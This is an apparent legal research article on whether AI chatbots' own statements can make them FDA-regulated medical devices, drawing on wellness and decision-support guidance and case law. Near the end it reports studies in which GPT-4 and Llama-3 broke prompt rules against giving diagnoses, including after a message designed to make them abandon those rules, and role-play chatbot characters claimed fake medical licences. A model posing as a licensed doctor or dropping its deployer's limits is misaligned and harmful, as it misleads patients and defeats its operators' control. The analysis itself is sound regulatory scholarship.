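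The main change is that the FDA now allows products to estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose for wellness purposes if the sensing is non-invasive and the product meets several other conditions. The company must not intend it for diagnosing or treating disease, or as a substitute for an authorised device. The product's claims, functions and outputs must not guide specific medical action. If its numbers look like the ones doctors use, the company must have validated them.

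The FDA also listed features that disqualify a product, and it looks for them in the user interface and the functionality as well as in labeling and advertising. They include:

- references to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds;
- alarms or prompts that recommend specific clinical action;
- guidance on treatment;
- claims that the product is "medical or clinical grade" or as accurate as a clinical device;
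- statements that the product is for screening, diagnosing, monitoring or managing a disease.

A product can still suggest that a user see a health professional about an unusual reading. But the notification must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, give a clinical threshold, recommend treatment, or amount to ongoing monitoring of a disease.

One of the FDA's examples is a wrist-worn device, much like WHOOP's, for assessing activity and recovery that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure. The agency treats it as a wellness product if the company has validated the blood pressure values, unless a claim about any of its functions implies medical use. The FDA thus no longer considers estimating blood pressure medical in itself. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) calls this a departure from the 2025 position, while Troutman Pepper Locke sees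 it as a more faithful application of the intended use test.

WHOOP's original marketing would still have failed under the new policy, which rules out the phrase "medical-grade". The coloured gauge might also have failed if the FDA had regarded its target range as a diagnostic threshold. Two days after the policy came out, the consultancy Innolitics concluded in *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) that the agency had created an exception and "explicitly excluded Whoop's case" from it.

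That prediction did not hold. On June 17, 2026, the FDA closed the matter with a short, two-paragraph letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). The agency cited WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labeling, along with the new guidance, and said it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the feature "as modified". It did not describe the changes. According to WHOOP's account in SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the company trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and then checked the results against clinical readings.

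WHOOP kept its feature, but the FDA never conceded that it had been wrong about the original version or declared that the modified one is not a device. The letter does not cover other products or later modifications, so WHOOP could face the same question again if it redesigns the feature. The product, its labeling and the agency's policy changed over those eleven months, but the statute and the intended use regulation did not.

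### Where the line runs

The pairs below show that small changes in wording can matter. The first five adapt examples and rules from the guidance on wellness claims, and the last two apply its rules on sensors and notifications. All assume a low-risk product whose functions match its claims.

| Wellness wording | Medical wording | What makes the second medical |
|---|---|---|
| This app helps you manage stress. | This app helps you manage your anxiety disorder. | The app is for managing a disorder |
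| Tracking your sleep, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help you live well with anxiety. | Tracking your sleep treats your anxiety. | A promise of treatment replaces a modest lifestyle claim |
| This program helps you reach a healthy weight. | This program helps you overcome obesity. | The program is for treating a condition |
| This program improves sexual performance. | This program improves erectile dysfunction. | The program is for treating a condition |
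| Exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help reduce your risk of high blood pressure. | Exercise with this app prevents high blood pressure. | The app promises prevention |
| See your blood pressure alongside your sleep. | See your medical-grade blood pressure alongside your sleep. | "Medical-grade" implies clinical use |
| It may help to ask a health professional about this reading. | It may help to ask a health professional about your hypertension. | The notification names a disease |

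Naming a disease does not always make a product a device, as the second and fifth rows show. This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's list of disqualifying features, which includes any reference to a specific disease. Read literally, the list would rule out the whole second kind of wellness claim. The FDA probably meant the list for products that report body measurements, since it appears in the middle of the discussion of sensors, but the agency does not say so.

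Careful wording also doesn't keep every product from being regulated as a device. The guidance describes a glucose monitor whose maker markets it for learning about nutrition and warns diabetics not to use it. The FDA accepts this as a wellness claim, but the monitor's microneedles pierce the skin, so it isn't a low-risk wellness product.

The guidance contains no example of a chatbot, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products, but the consultancy Innolitics applies it to them. In its view, a company can offer a stress coach as a wellness product, but a chatbot built on the same model is a device if the company claims it treats depression. Innolitics advises developers to constrain the model's output as well as the claims on their website, because the FDA treats the interface and functionality as evidence of intended use.

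This advice is sensible, but it goes beyond the examples. A developer writes an ordinary notification and decides when it will appear, so if it names a disease, the developer chose that wording. But a chatbot marketed for stress could produce the medical wording in the table's last row on its own, and the FDA has not said whether that wording would count as part of the product's functionality.

### Letters to makers of chatbots

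A search on December 6, 2026 found no FDA warning letter from 2025 or 2026 that accused the maker of a chatbot or other generative AI product of selling an unauthorised device. It also found no letter that used a model's unscripted statements as evidence of intended use.

King & Spalding's *2025 Device Marketing Enforcement Letters* provides the most complete support for this. It lists 31 letters from the FDA's device centre and the form of communication at issue in each. None went to a chatbot maker. Twenty-four concerned website material, though twelve of those were nearly simultaneous letters about breast binders. Other evidence included brochures, user manuals, emails, a video and, in one case, a company's notes on its design history.

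The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) lists five letters about device promotion from April to June. The recipients include the makers of a smart baby sleeper and an eyelid cleaner, but no chatbot maker. For the other months, the conclusion depends on the search alone. The FDA can also take months to publish a letter. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026), which covers January to March, includes three letters that the agency issued in 2025. The FDA could therefore have recently sent a chatbot company a letter that is not yet public.

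Several FDA letters involve AI, but none relies on an AI model's claims about itself. SeniorLife called its functions "agents", but everything the FDA quoted against it was website copy. In *Technological Medical Advancements LLC* (2025), a letter to a maker of medical lasers, the FDA reviewed a one-page instruction sheet for an AI feature, but the claims it quoted were the company's own promotional statements about the lasers. A letter of April 2026 concerned a company's internal use of AI, not its marketing or the purpose of a chatbot. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) explains that the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing duties, and Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* lists a letter of April 2 to Purolea Cosmetics Lab.

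The WHOOP letter comes closest to relying on output, because the FDA cited the blood pressure reading and the coloured gauge that users saw. The software calculated each number, but WHOOP chose to have it calculate blood pressure and chose how to display the result. The reading was evidence of those choices, which are easier to attribute to a company than a sentence a model writes in reply to one user.

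The FDA may still regulate chatbots despite the lack of letters. In a discussion paper dated August 18, 2026, it asked for views on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). By November it had received hundreds of comments from patients, health care providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Some critics want it to move faster. *AI in Medicine* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), for example, argues that OpenAI cannot keep ChatGPT Health out of device regulation just by saying it is not a diagnostic tool.

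## Can an unscripted statement count as the maker's claim?

In its 2025 and 2026 letters, the FDA quoted websites, app store pages and brochures, all of which people wrote. A regulator who wanted to use a chatbot's own words in the same way would have to borrow from rules about salespeople, pamphlets and Facebook pages. The argument has four premises:

1. Statements by the company responsible for a product, or by its representatives, are evidence of what the company intends the product to do.
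2. A deployed model's output is a statement of that kind.
3. The output gives the product a medical purpose, such as diagnosis.
4. The output is enough, alone or with other evidence, to establish that intended use.

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose chat app, and a user of the app reads the sentence "I can diagnose your rash." It could have reached the user in any of five ways:

- The company printed it in an advertisement.
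- The company's system prompt makes the model open every conversation with it.
- The model often produces it without instruction, because training rewarded sentences like it.
- A character that another user created produces it.
- The model produces it once, after a user has spent ten minutes coaxing it.

The words are the same each time, but the company has much more to do with the advertisement than with the coaxed reply.

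### Why a company's words are evidence

Under the intended use regulation, a company's own statements, including its advertisements, can show its intent. Even lawyers who think the government must always prove a market claim accept this.

One can still object that the rule's rationale doesn't cover everything a product emits. An advertisement is good evidence of intent because somebody decided to sell the product that way. If nobody decided that the product should say a particular sentence, that sentence is weak evidence of anyone's intent, even if it fits the wording of the regulation.

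The usual reply is that the law judges intent from outward evidence. In contract law, which the First Circuit used as a comparison in *Facteau*, a seller can be bound by a mistaken offer that the buyer reasonably took at face value. By analogy, a company could not avoid responsibility for its advertisement by proving that the copywriter misunderstood the product. I find the reply convincing for words the company has put out as its own.

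 It does not settle whether a model's words are among them.

### The salesperson who goes off script

The regulation also counts statements by a company's "representatives", so a model that makes an unscripted claim can naturally be compared to a salesperson who departs from the approved pitch. Under ordinary agency principles, a company often has to answer to customers for what its salespeople tell them on the job, even when it told them not to say it, because it put them in a position to speak on its behalf. A company that gives a model its brand and a chat window has arguably put the model in the same position.

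But a company can be responsible for a remark it didn't intend. If one salesperson claims that a lecture-room laser treats arthritis, and the training manual forbids such claims, the remark is weak evidence of the company's plans. The same claim from the whole sales force is much stronger evidence. Acclarent's trainers, for example, encouraged new staff to promote Stratus for use with steroids.

The same trained model holds every conversation, so a habit of claiming to diagnose rashes is more like the conduct of a whole sales force than one employee's slip. But a salesperson learns the company's real plans from managers and colleagues, and an off-script remark can reveal them. A model has access to those plans only if they appear in its training data or prompt.

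Software probably cannot be a representative in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law, which American courts often consult, states that a computer program cannot be an agent. It treats the program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions unexpectedly. The FDA's wording also implies that a representative is a person or organisation. *Addressing Misinformation About Medical Devices and Prescription Drugs* (2024), an FDA draft guidance, includes "any persons communicating on behalf of these entities" in the term "firms".

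A recent decision on computer hacking points the same way. In August 2026, Techdirt reported a Ninth Circuit ruling that a person, not an AI agent, is the one "accessing" a computer under the federal hacking statute. The hard part is determining which person. The ruling interprets a different statute, so it does not directly affect the FDA's regulation.

This helps companies less than it might seem. If the model is only an instrument, a regulator can stop calling it a "representative" and argue that the company itself made the statement through it. The company would then have to explain why someone else was controlling the model. It could do so for the coaxed reply, since the user worked to get it, but hardly for the greeting.

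### The airline that had to honour its chatbot's words

A Canadian tribunal took roughly this approach in a dispute over a plane ticket. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page the chatbot linked to gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay.

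In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission", writing that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that it made no difference whether information came from a static page or a chatbot. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

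Rivers's reasoning is more useful to a device regulator because it did not require deciding whether a chatbot could be an agent. The FDA already treats company websites as labeling, so if a chatbot's answers are website content, "I can diagnose your rash" starts to look like the sentences the FDA quoted against SeniorLife.

The decision has serious limits as a precedent, however. It comes from British Columbia's small claims tribunal and binds no American court. Air Canada, which sent an employee to represent it, never explained why it should escape responsibility or what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so somebody may have written the chatbot's answer in advance.

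The larger difficulty is that Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless statement, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss, but not intent. Air Canada lost because it took too little care to keep its chatbot accurate. If anything, that finding is a reason to doubt that the company meant what the chatbot told customers. *Moffatt* supports holding a company responsible for its chatbot's words, but it gives little support for inferring the company's purpose from them.

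It also matters that Moffatt asked an ordinary question and had no reason to distrust the answer. Someone who spends ten minutes coaxing a model into a claim has a weaker case for relying on it.

### Words that a company adopts

A company can become responsible for a claim it did not write by endorsing it. The FDA took this position in a December 2012 warning letter to AMARC Enterprises, which marketed a supplement called Poly-MVA (Gaffney, 2013, *FDA Censures Company for 'Liking' Unapproved Claim on Facebook*). The company's Facebook account had "liked" a customer's post. According to Emord & Associates' *FDA Dislikes Supplement Company's Facebook "Like"*, the customer credited the product with helping to "keep cancer at bay without the use of chemo and radiation".

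The agency went further with Zarbee's, which sells cough syrup. It cited six customer comments, all liked by Zarbee's, about conditions including insomnia, bronchitis and pneumonia. The agency called the comments "evidence of intended use in the form of personal testimonials" and treated the likes as equivalent to endorsements or promotions, according to RAPS (2014), a professional society for regulatory staff.

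These letters show what the FDA was willing to argue, but a court might not accept those arguments. The like was also a small part of the case against AMARC. Robinson Bradshaw's *The FDA & Social Media* notes that most of the letter to AMARC concerned website copy, information packets and testimonials, and the Facebook post appeared about three quarters of the way through. A later RAPS article found that the FDA had not cited a like since July 2014, even in a record batch of letters about Facebook.

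Still, the idea of adoption fits "I can diagnose your rash" well if graders repeatedly approved that sentence during training. Developers often have people or automated scorers grade a model's sample answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like those with high grades. In that case, the company would have done something similar to liking the sentence, and then arranged for millions of users to see it.

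The comparison to liking a post fails if the graders were rewarding something else. A like applies to a particular post, but graders might have preferred answers that sounded confident and helpful, and the claim to diagnose could have been a side effect. A regulator would want to see the grading instructions. A company that licenses a model may also know nothing about how the developer graded answers, although it chose the model and can test it before launch.

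A second letter from the same batch of FDA activity may be the nearest thing to a precedent on automated output. Emord & Associates say it drew on how a company's website search field operated, and they advise supplement companies to check their own. A company doesn't choose what customers type into a search field, but it decides how the search works and usually writes the pages that the search returns. A language model composes each answer afresh, so the company has less direct control over the wording.

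### Third parties and user-made characters

Companies are not automatically responsible for what outsiders claim about their products. In one example from the FDA's 2024 draft, a sports celebrity blogs that a cold therapy device speeds healing, although the FDA has cleared the device only for temporary pain relief. The agency treats this as misinformation from an "independent third party", meaning a person or entity not acting on the firm's behalf.

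The draft is mainly about how a firm can respond. If the firm posts a correction that follows the recommendations, the FDA does not intend to use the correction "standing alone" as evidence of a new intended use. That policy covers only products that have an approved or cleared use or are exempt from premarket notification. It does not cover a firm's correction of its own false statements.

A user who creates a dermatologist character on a chat platform looks like an independent third party too. The platform didn't ask for a dermatologist and may not know that the character exists. If the user wrote a blog post claiming that the character could diagnose rashes, the case would closely resemble that of the sports celebrity.

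But the user wrote only a short description, and the company's model composed the sentence "I can diagnose your rash" inside the company's app. Consumer Federation of America (2025) makes this point in a complaint about "Therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta AI. It argues that the people who create characters "do not control how the LLM functions", while the companies build, maintain and deploy the models. On this view, creating a character is more like choosing settings than writing its statements.

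In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed a related claim to go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI heavily. She alleged, among other things, that the company deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people and with others labeled "Psychologist" or "Therapist". The court held that she had adequately alleged deceptive conduct under Florida's consumer protection law, and it did not treat the characters' statements as too remote from the company to support the claim.

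The law professor Eric Goldman thinks this was a mistake. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, he argues that a character's insistence that it is real "isn't marketing at all" but part of the editorial content, and that the therapist labels sound more like gameplay than an offer of licensed services. This is probably the best objection to attributing a character's words to the platform, since a novelist who writes a doctor into a book is not advertising medical care.

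The objection is persuasive for a character in an obvious adventure story, but less so when someone searches for help with a skin complaint, finds a character named for that purpose and gets an apparently serious offer to diagnose it. The platform's conduct then matters a good deal. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff alleged that purported mental health professionals were among the characters the site recommended most often. A platform that recommends a dermatologist character has endorsed it at least as clearly as AMARC endorsed a Facebook post.

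The ruling came before any evidence, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. It also concerned deception, not intended use.

### Whether output can be labeling

A regulator might avoid the problem of representatives by arguing that the output is part of the product's labeling. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kordel v. United States* (1948). Kordel sold health food products and supplied shops with pamphlets about what the products could do. Shops displayed some of the pamphlets and gave away, sold or mailed others to customers. In thirteen of the twenty counts against him, the pamphlets had travelled separately from the products, in one instance a year and a half later.

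The Court rejected Kordel's argument that pamphlets shipped separately did not "accompany" the products and so were not labeling. It said that one thing accompanies another "when it supplements or explains it", as a committee report accompanies a bill, and that the "textual relationship" between them is what matters. The four dissenters accepted this reading of "labeling" but objected to convicting Kordel of shipping misbranded drugs when the offending text had arrived later.

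On the same day, the Court applied the rule to devices in *United States v. Urbuteit*. The machines in that case carried no labeling except a name and serial number. The practitioner who received them used leaflets to explain the machines to patients and to sell some of them. The Court held that the government could seize the machines as misbranded even though the leaflets had been shipped separately.

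Much of this reasoning applies to a chatbot. The on-screen sentence "I can diagnose your rash" is written matter, and it explains what the app is for. The Court stressed that buyers of Kordel's products had no other source of directions. Many people similarly learn what a chat app can do by asking it. Timing is also less of a problem than in *Kordel*, because the company delivers the service and the sentence together.

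The test would not cover all of a model's medical output. "That rash is probably shingles" describes the rash rather than the app, so it is a result the product generates, like a thermometer's reading. Statements about the app's purpose are therefore better candidates for labeling than diagnoses are, even though a regulator may learn more about what the software does from a diagnosis.

The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's observation, elsewhere in the opinion, that Kordel's literature was "designed for use in the distribution and sale of the drug" and that sellers had used it that way. The greeting meets that description because the company wrote it to introduce the product, but the coaxed reply does not. The trained habit falls somewhere in between, and the answer may depend on whether the company wanted the model to promote its own abilities.

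*Kordel* does not explicitly require a human author, but the Court had no reason to consider any other kind, so extending the case to unscripted output is an inference. Doing so would also be harsh on companies whose products are already devices. False labeling makes a device misbranded whether or not anyone meant to deceive, so a company could be in breach because its model invented a single false fact about its own abilities.

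### Whether output is speech, and whose

Character Technologies also asked the *Garcia* court to dismiss the whole case, arguing that users have a First Amendment right to receive what its chatbot characters produce. Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She thought the company had relied on analogies to video games and social media without explaining why words that a language model strings together are expressive.

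The judge drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett wondered whether a platform that hands its moderation decisions to an AI tool has made an expressive choice of its own. The question about intent is similar. If nobody at a company chose a message, it is doubtful that the company expressed it or that it shows what the company intended.

Goldman finds the judge's doubt about speech baffling, since speech is stringing words together. He argues that a court could reasonably ask instead who the speaker is. He points out that Character Technologies relied on the rights of listeners, which let it avoid saying whether it publishes its characters' words and left it free to deny doing so in other cases.

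Device law would make that ambiguity harder to maintain, because a company that claimed the output as its own protected speech could not easily tell the FDA that it was nobody's statement. The government also faces a difficult choice. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief in *Garcia* that model output should not count as speech because it lacks human intent and comes from statistical methods. A regulator that adopted this argument to defeat a First Amendment defence would undercut its own claim that the output shows what people at the company intended.

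Whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech remains unsettled. According to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment*, a Georgia state court suggested that it could be expressive speech. In Florida, Character Technologies sought permission for an immediate appeal, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* recounts, but the case settled without an appellate ruling on the question. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide which answers an AI may give. The dispute has since moved to other cases, including a federal suit described in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, in which a widow contests OpenAI's First Amendment defense over ChatGPT's alleged help to a mass shooter.

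Even if the companies clearly won a ruling that model output is protected speech, the government could still use that output in an FDA case, because courts already allow protected speech as evidence of intent. The more important unresolved issue is whether a model's unscripted statement can be attributed to its maker.

### From a sentence to a medical purpose

If a regulator can show that the company is responsible for the sentence "I can diagnose your rash", that sentence seems to match the statutory definition of a device almost word for word. The claim need not be true, as the case about honey showed.

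When a product tells someone with a rash that it can diagnose "your rash", it is inviting that person to use it for diagnosis. A company could answer that "can" describes an ability, not a purpose. A general-purpose model can do many things its maker never intended, just as a kitchen knife can lance a boil. This answer works better for a list of technical abilities than for an offer to a particular person.

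Pointing out that most people use the app for other things also helps the company little, because the FDA judges each software function separately. Its better argument is that context matters, because the same words do not offer anyone a diagnosis when the model writes them for a character in a hospital drama or for a sample advertisement that a user requested.

The rest of the conversation can help show whether the model's sentence was an offer to diagnose. If the user uploads a photo and the model names a likely disease, that medical output confirms the offer. If the model instead declines and suggests a doctor, the sentence looks more like a slip. A credential claim such as "I am a dermatologist" requires more inference, because it contains no offer and only implies that the software can diagnose.

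### How much one sentence can prove

Law firms that advise technology companies disagree about how far a regulator can rely on a model's output to establish medical intent. Mintz's *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In*, written when chatbots were first arriving in search engines, found no discernible medical intent unless a company promotes its chatbot as a source of medical advice. It argued that developers had not built these systems for medicine, and that merely knowing about medical use was not enough under the 2021 regulation.

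That second reason is weaker than it looks, because the regulation's limit on using a company's knowledge does not cover most chatbots. Mintz may still be right about the result. A general-purpose model will probably produce almost any sentence if it is asked enough questions, so a single screenshot is very weak evidence of what its maker intends.

Cooley took a much broader view in 2026, after Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies. It argued that the FDA considers how a product is actually used and "what it actually communicates", and that existing law is more than sufficient to cover chatbot platforms with diagnostic or treatment functions. The firm attributed the lack of FDA action to timing and limited resources. It cited the intended use regulation and the surgeons' gloves case to support its general approach, but neither deals with a product that generates its own claims.

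Both positions are compatible with the view that output matters mainly in combination with other evidence. The FDA itself has used adopted words to reinforce a case, citing AMARC's "like" after pages of the company's own claims. With a chatbot, the other evidence might be a prompt that encourages medical questions, a record of how often the model claims to diagnose, or complaints that the company received and ignored.

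What led the user to ask also matters. According to the trade magazine MM+M, the FDA's policy on questions about unapproved uses distinguishes unsolicited requests, which come from people completely independent of the firm, from requests that the firm prompts "in any way". The policy covers requests to companies, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy. By that analogy, a request is unsolicited if the user coaxes a claim out of the model, but not if the user is responding to a greeting that offers help with rashes.

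Some litigants want to use a model's output as direct evidence of what a company was thinking. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, describes a "sensational" theory in the activist Robby Starbuck's libel suit against Google, involving a chatbot that allegedly "rats out its maker". Starbuck must show actual malice, meaning that Google knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

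The equivalent in a device case would be a model that outputs, "My developers built me to diagnose rashes." This statement should carry very little weight by itself. The model may be repeating its system prompt, which the regulator can request, or it may be generating a plausible sentence about a company whose plans it has no access to.

### The rash sentence in its five versions

The table applies the argument to each version of "I can diagnose your rash". It leaves out the premise that a company's statements are evidence of intent, because that premise is settled for all five. The last column separates what authorities have decided from what is only inferred.

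| How the sentence arises | Is it the company's statement? | Does it give a medical purpose? | Is it enough? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Yes | Yes | Usually, even alone | The regulation, court decisions and FDA letters |
| Greeting fixed by the system prompt | Yes | Yes | Probably, even alone | A short inference from the rules on websites and labeling |
| Habit rewarded in training | Probably, if the company rewarded or knowingly kept it | Yes, if users meet it as a serious offer | Perhaps, with evidence of what the company rewarded or knew | Inference, with some support from *Moffatt* and the letters about likes |
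| User-made character | Disputed | Depends on whether it reads as fiction | Not alone; stronger if the platform recommends the character | Inference; *Garcia* let a similar deception claim proceed |
| One coaxed reply | Doubtful | In its words, but the context weakens it | No | Inference from the objective test and the policy on unsolicited requests |

The greeting is the easiest of the four model-generated versions to classify because it is effectively scripted. Someone at the company chose the words, and the model only repeats them. A company that moved its diagnostic claim from the website into the system prompt would still be making that claim.

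The trained habit is a harder case, and the one companies are most likely to face. A company may never have asked for the claim, but its own process produced it, and the company can usually find out how often it appears. If a company tests its model, sees the claim in a large share of skin-related conversations and releases the model unchanged, a regulator does not need to call the model a representative, because the release is the company's own conduct and the test results show what it knew at the time.

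For the user-made character, responsibility depends heavily on what the platform does after the character appears. Hosting it among millions of others is weak evidence of intent, but recommending it to people who search for skin problems is much stronger evidence, because the platform is then choosing who should use it and for what.

The coaxed reply should not count as the maker's claim on any sensible reading, since the user supplied most of the purpose. That could change if thousands of users got the same sentence by asking one plain question about a rash. The reply would then not depend on coaxing, and the company would face the same problem as with a trained habit.

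## What models do when tested, and whether behavior shows intent

A model's sentence is product behavior even if it is nobody's statement. The intended use regulation lists "design or composition" alongside a company's expressions, so a regulator can ask what the software does, how regularly it does it, and how much of that the company chose, without deciding whose words they were. Researchers and journalists have run tests relevant to the first two questions, but the third is harder to test from outside the company.

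### Which decision support escapes device law

Some software that gives medical recommendations is not a device, and the statutory test for it helps to show which of a model's answers matter. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria. A software function is outside the device definition only if it meets all of them:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
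2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

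The guidance dates from January 29, 2026. It makes a small correction to the January 6 version, which replaced the agency's 2022 guidance.

The FDA's criterion on images covers any image that software analyses for a medical purpose, even if nobody took the image for that purpose. That presumably includes a phone photo of a rash, so software intended to diagnose rashes from such photos would fail the criterion even if all its users were dermatologists.

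The FDA distinguishes between recommendations that give a professional options to consider and those that give a specific output or directive. A prioritised list of arthritis treatments can qualify, but a sepsis alarm cannot. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 guidance clearly treated software that gave a single selected answer as a device. The 2026 version drops that language, and the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise meets the criteria.

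In one of the agency's examples, software uses a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest a single diagnosis for a professional to review, because the alternatives are highly improbable. A doctor might well ask a language model to do the same. Even so, Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the revised guidance keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift.

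The FDA recommends that a company trying to meet the criterion on independent review explain in plain language what information its software uses, how it works and how well it performed in testing. The agency does not think software for urgent decisions can meet this criterion, because a professional would probably lack the time to check the advice. People also rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry.

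*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on liability for misdiagnosis, argues that generative models fail the independent review criterion altogether, because their answers rest on a series of probabilities that no clinician can usefully inspect, and a model's account of its reasoning is just more output. This standard is probably too strict, since a doctor can compare a suggested antibiotic with a published guideline without knowing how the model arrived at it. The article's stronger point is that a model can cite a real source that does not support its claim, and the doctor will find out only by opening the source.

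### Why software for patients cannot qualify

The exclusion applies only if the recommendations go to a health care professional, whom the FDA defines as someone with a licence, registration or certification to provide care. Software that addresses its advice to patients fails the third criterion, however good the advice is. It also fails the fourth, because that criterion refers to the same professional. The FDA's example is a calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take. A chatbot that advises patients fails the third criterion even if it claims to be a doctor, because the criterion concerns who receives the advice.

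The guidance states without qualification that software functions providing recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. But losing the exclusion from that definition does not by itself make a consumer chatbot a device, because the function must still have a medical intended use. Even then, enforcement discretion may cover it. The criteria help identify device-like advice, but they can't establish that a company intended its chatbot to give it.

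### Telling a model to stay within the criteria

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether the May and October 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 would stay within these limits when told to. They told each model in the prompt that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and had no FDA authorisation. They also told it to support a professional's judgment but not replace it, and not to give specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in an emergency.

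The researchers first asked for advice on preventive care. They then described one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke or an opioid overdose. Last, they sent a message designed to get the model to abandon its rules. They ran each scenario five times, then repeated the exercise with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance. The table gives the share of answers they counted as device-like.

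| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Emergency, after pressure to drop the rules | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The pressure was mostly unnecessary, since GPT-4 had already broken its rules in every emergency. Each percentage is based on only 25 answers, so the variation in the last row may not mean much.

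The zeros for preventive care count only final answers. With the shorter prompt, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice in one family medicine run and three psychiatry runs, but a refusal quickly replaced the text. This looks like a separate filter, which someone would have had to build.

Some of the emergency advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for a trained clinician. Bystanders can follow other suggestions, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, although their table lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for an overdose.

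The 2026 guidance would probably not change the main result. The FDA is now more lenient towards software that gives a single answer, but only if the software meets the other criteria, and advice for an emergency still fails the criterion on independent review.

The experiment is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Meta intended, because Weissman and colleagues cast the models as clinical tools themselves and defined device-like function without regard to whether anyone intends or permits the use. The results are more useful for judging deployers. A system prompt that forbids diagnosis is some evidence that the company doesn't want the model to diagnose, but that evidence weakens once the company's own logs contain diagnoses by the model.

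### Newer models

GPT-4 and Llama-3 are long out of date, and a search in December 2026 found no repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies show, however, that current models rarely refuse medical questions. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) ran 20 models on 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health questions. Only two models refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mainly conversations about psychiatric medication or ones written as a clinician asking about patient care, and Claude Fable 5 refused three. *HealMed* (2026), which tested open-ended medical questions in nine languages, reports refusal rates of 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini-3-Flash.

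A model that doesn't refuse may still give only general information, so these figures don't show how often current models produce device-like answers. A test of ChatGPT Health, the consumer health tool OpenAI launched in January 2026, comes closer to measuring this. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool correctly handled classic emergencies such as stroke, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies overall. It directed patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours rather than to the emergency department.

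The errors matter for safety, but advice on how soon a particular patient needs care is medical output whether it is right or wrong. Such advice is also easier to connect with a purpose here than in a general assistant, because OpenAI built this product for health.

### False licence numbers on role-play sites

Credential claims have been tested less systematically. In June 2026, a month after Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA ran a similar investigation of other sites. Spotlight PA used online articles and message boards to identify ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). The reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, entered a description to create one. He then listed hypothetical symptoms, asked for a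 diagnosis and asked about credentials.

Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI claimed to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave false licence numbers. On Talkie, a ready-made character called "Dr. Jenna", with more than 1,300 followers, suggested that depression could explain the symptoms and asked about family history. It claimed to have practised for five years and gave its licence number as 12345.

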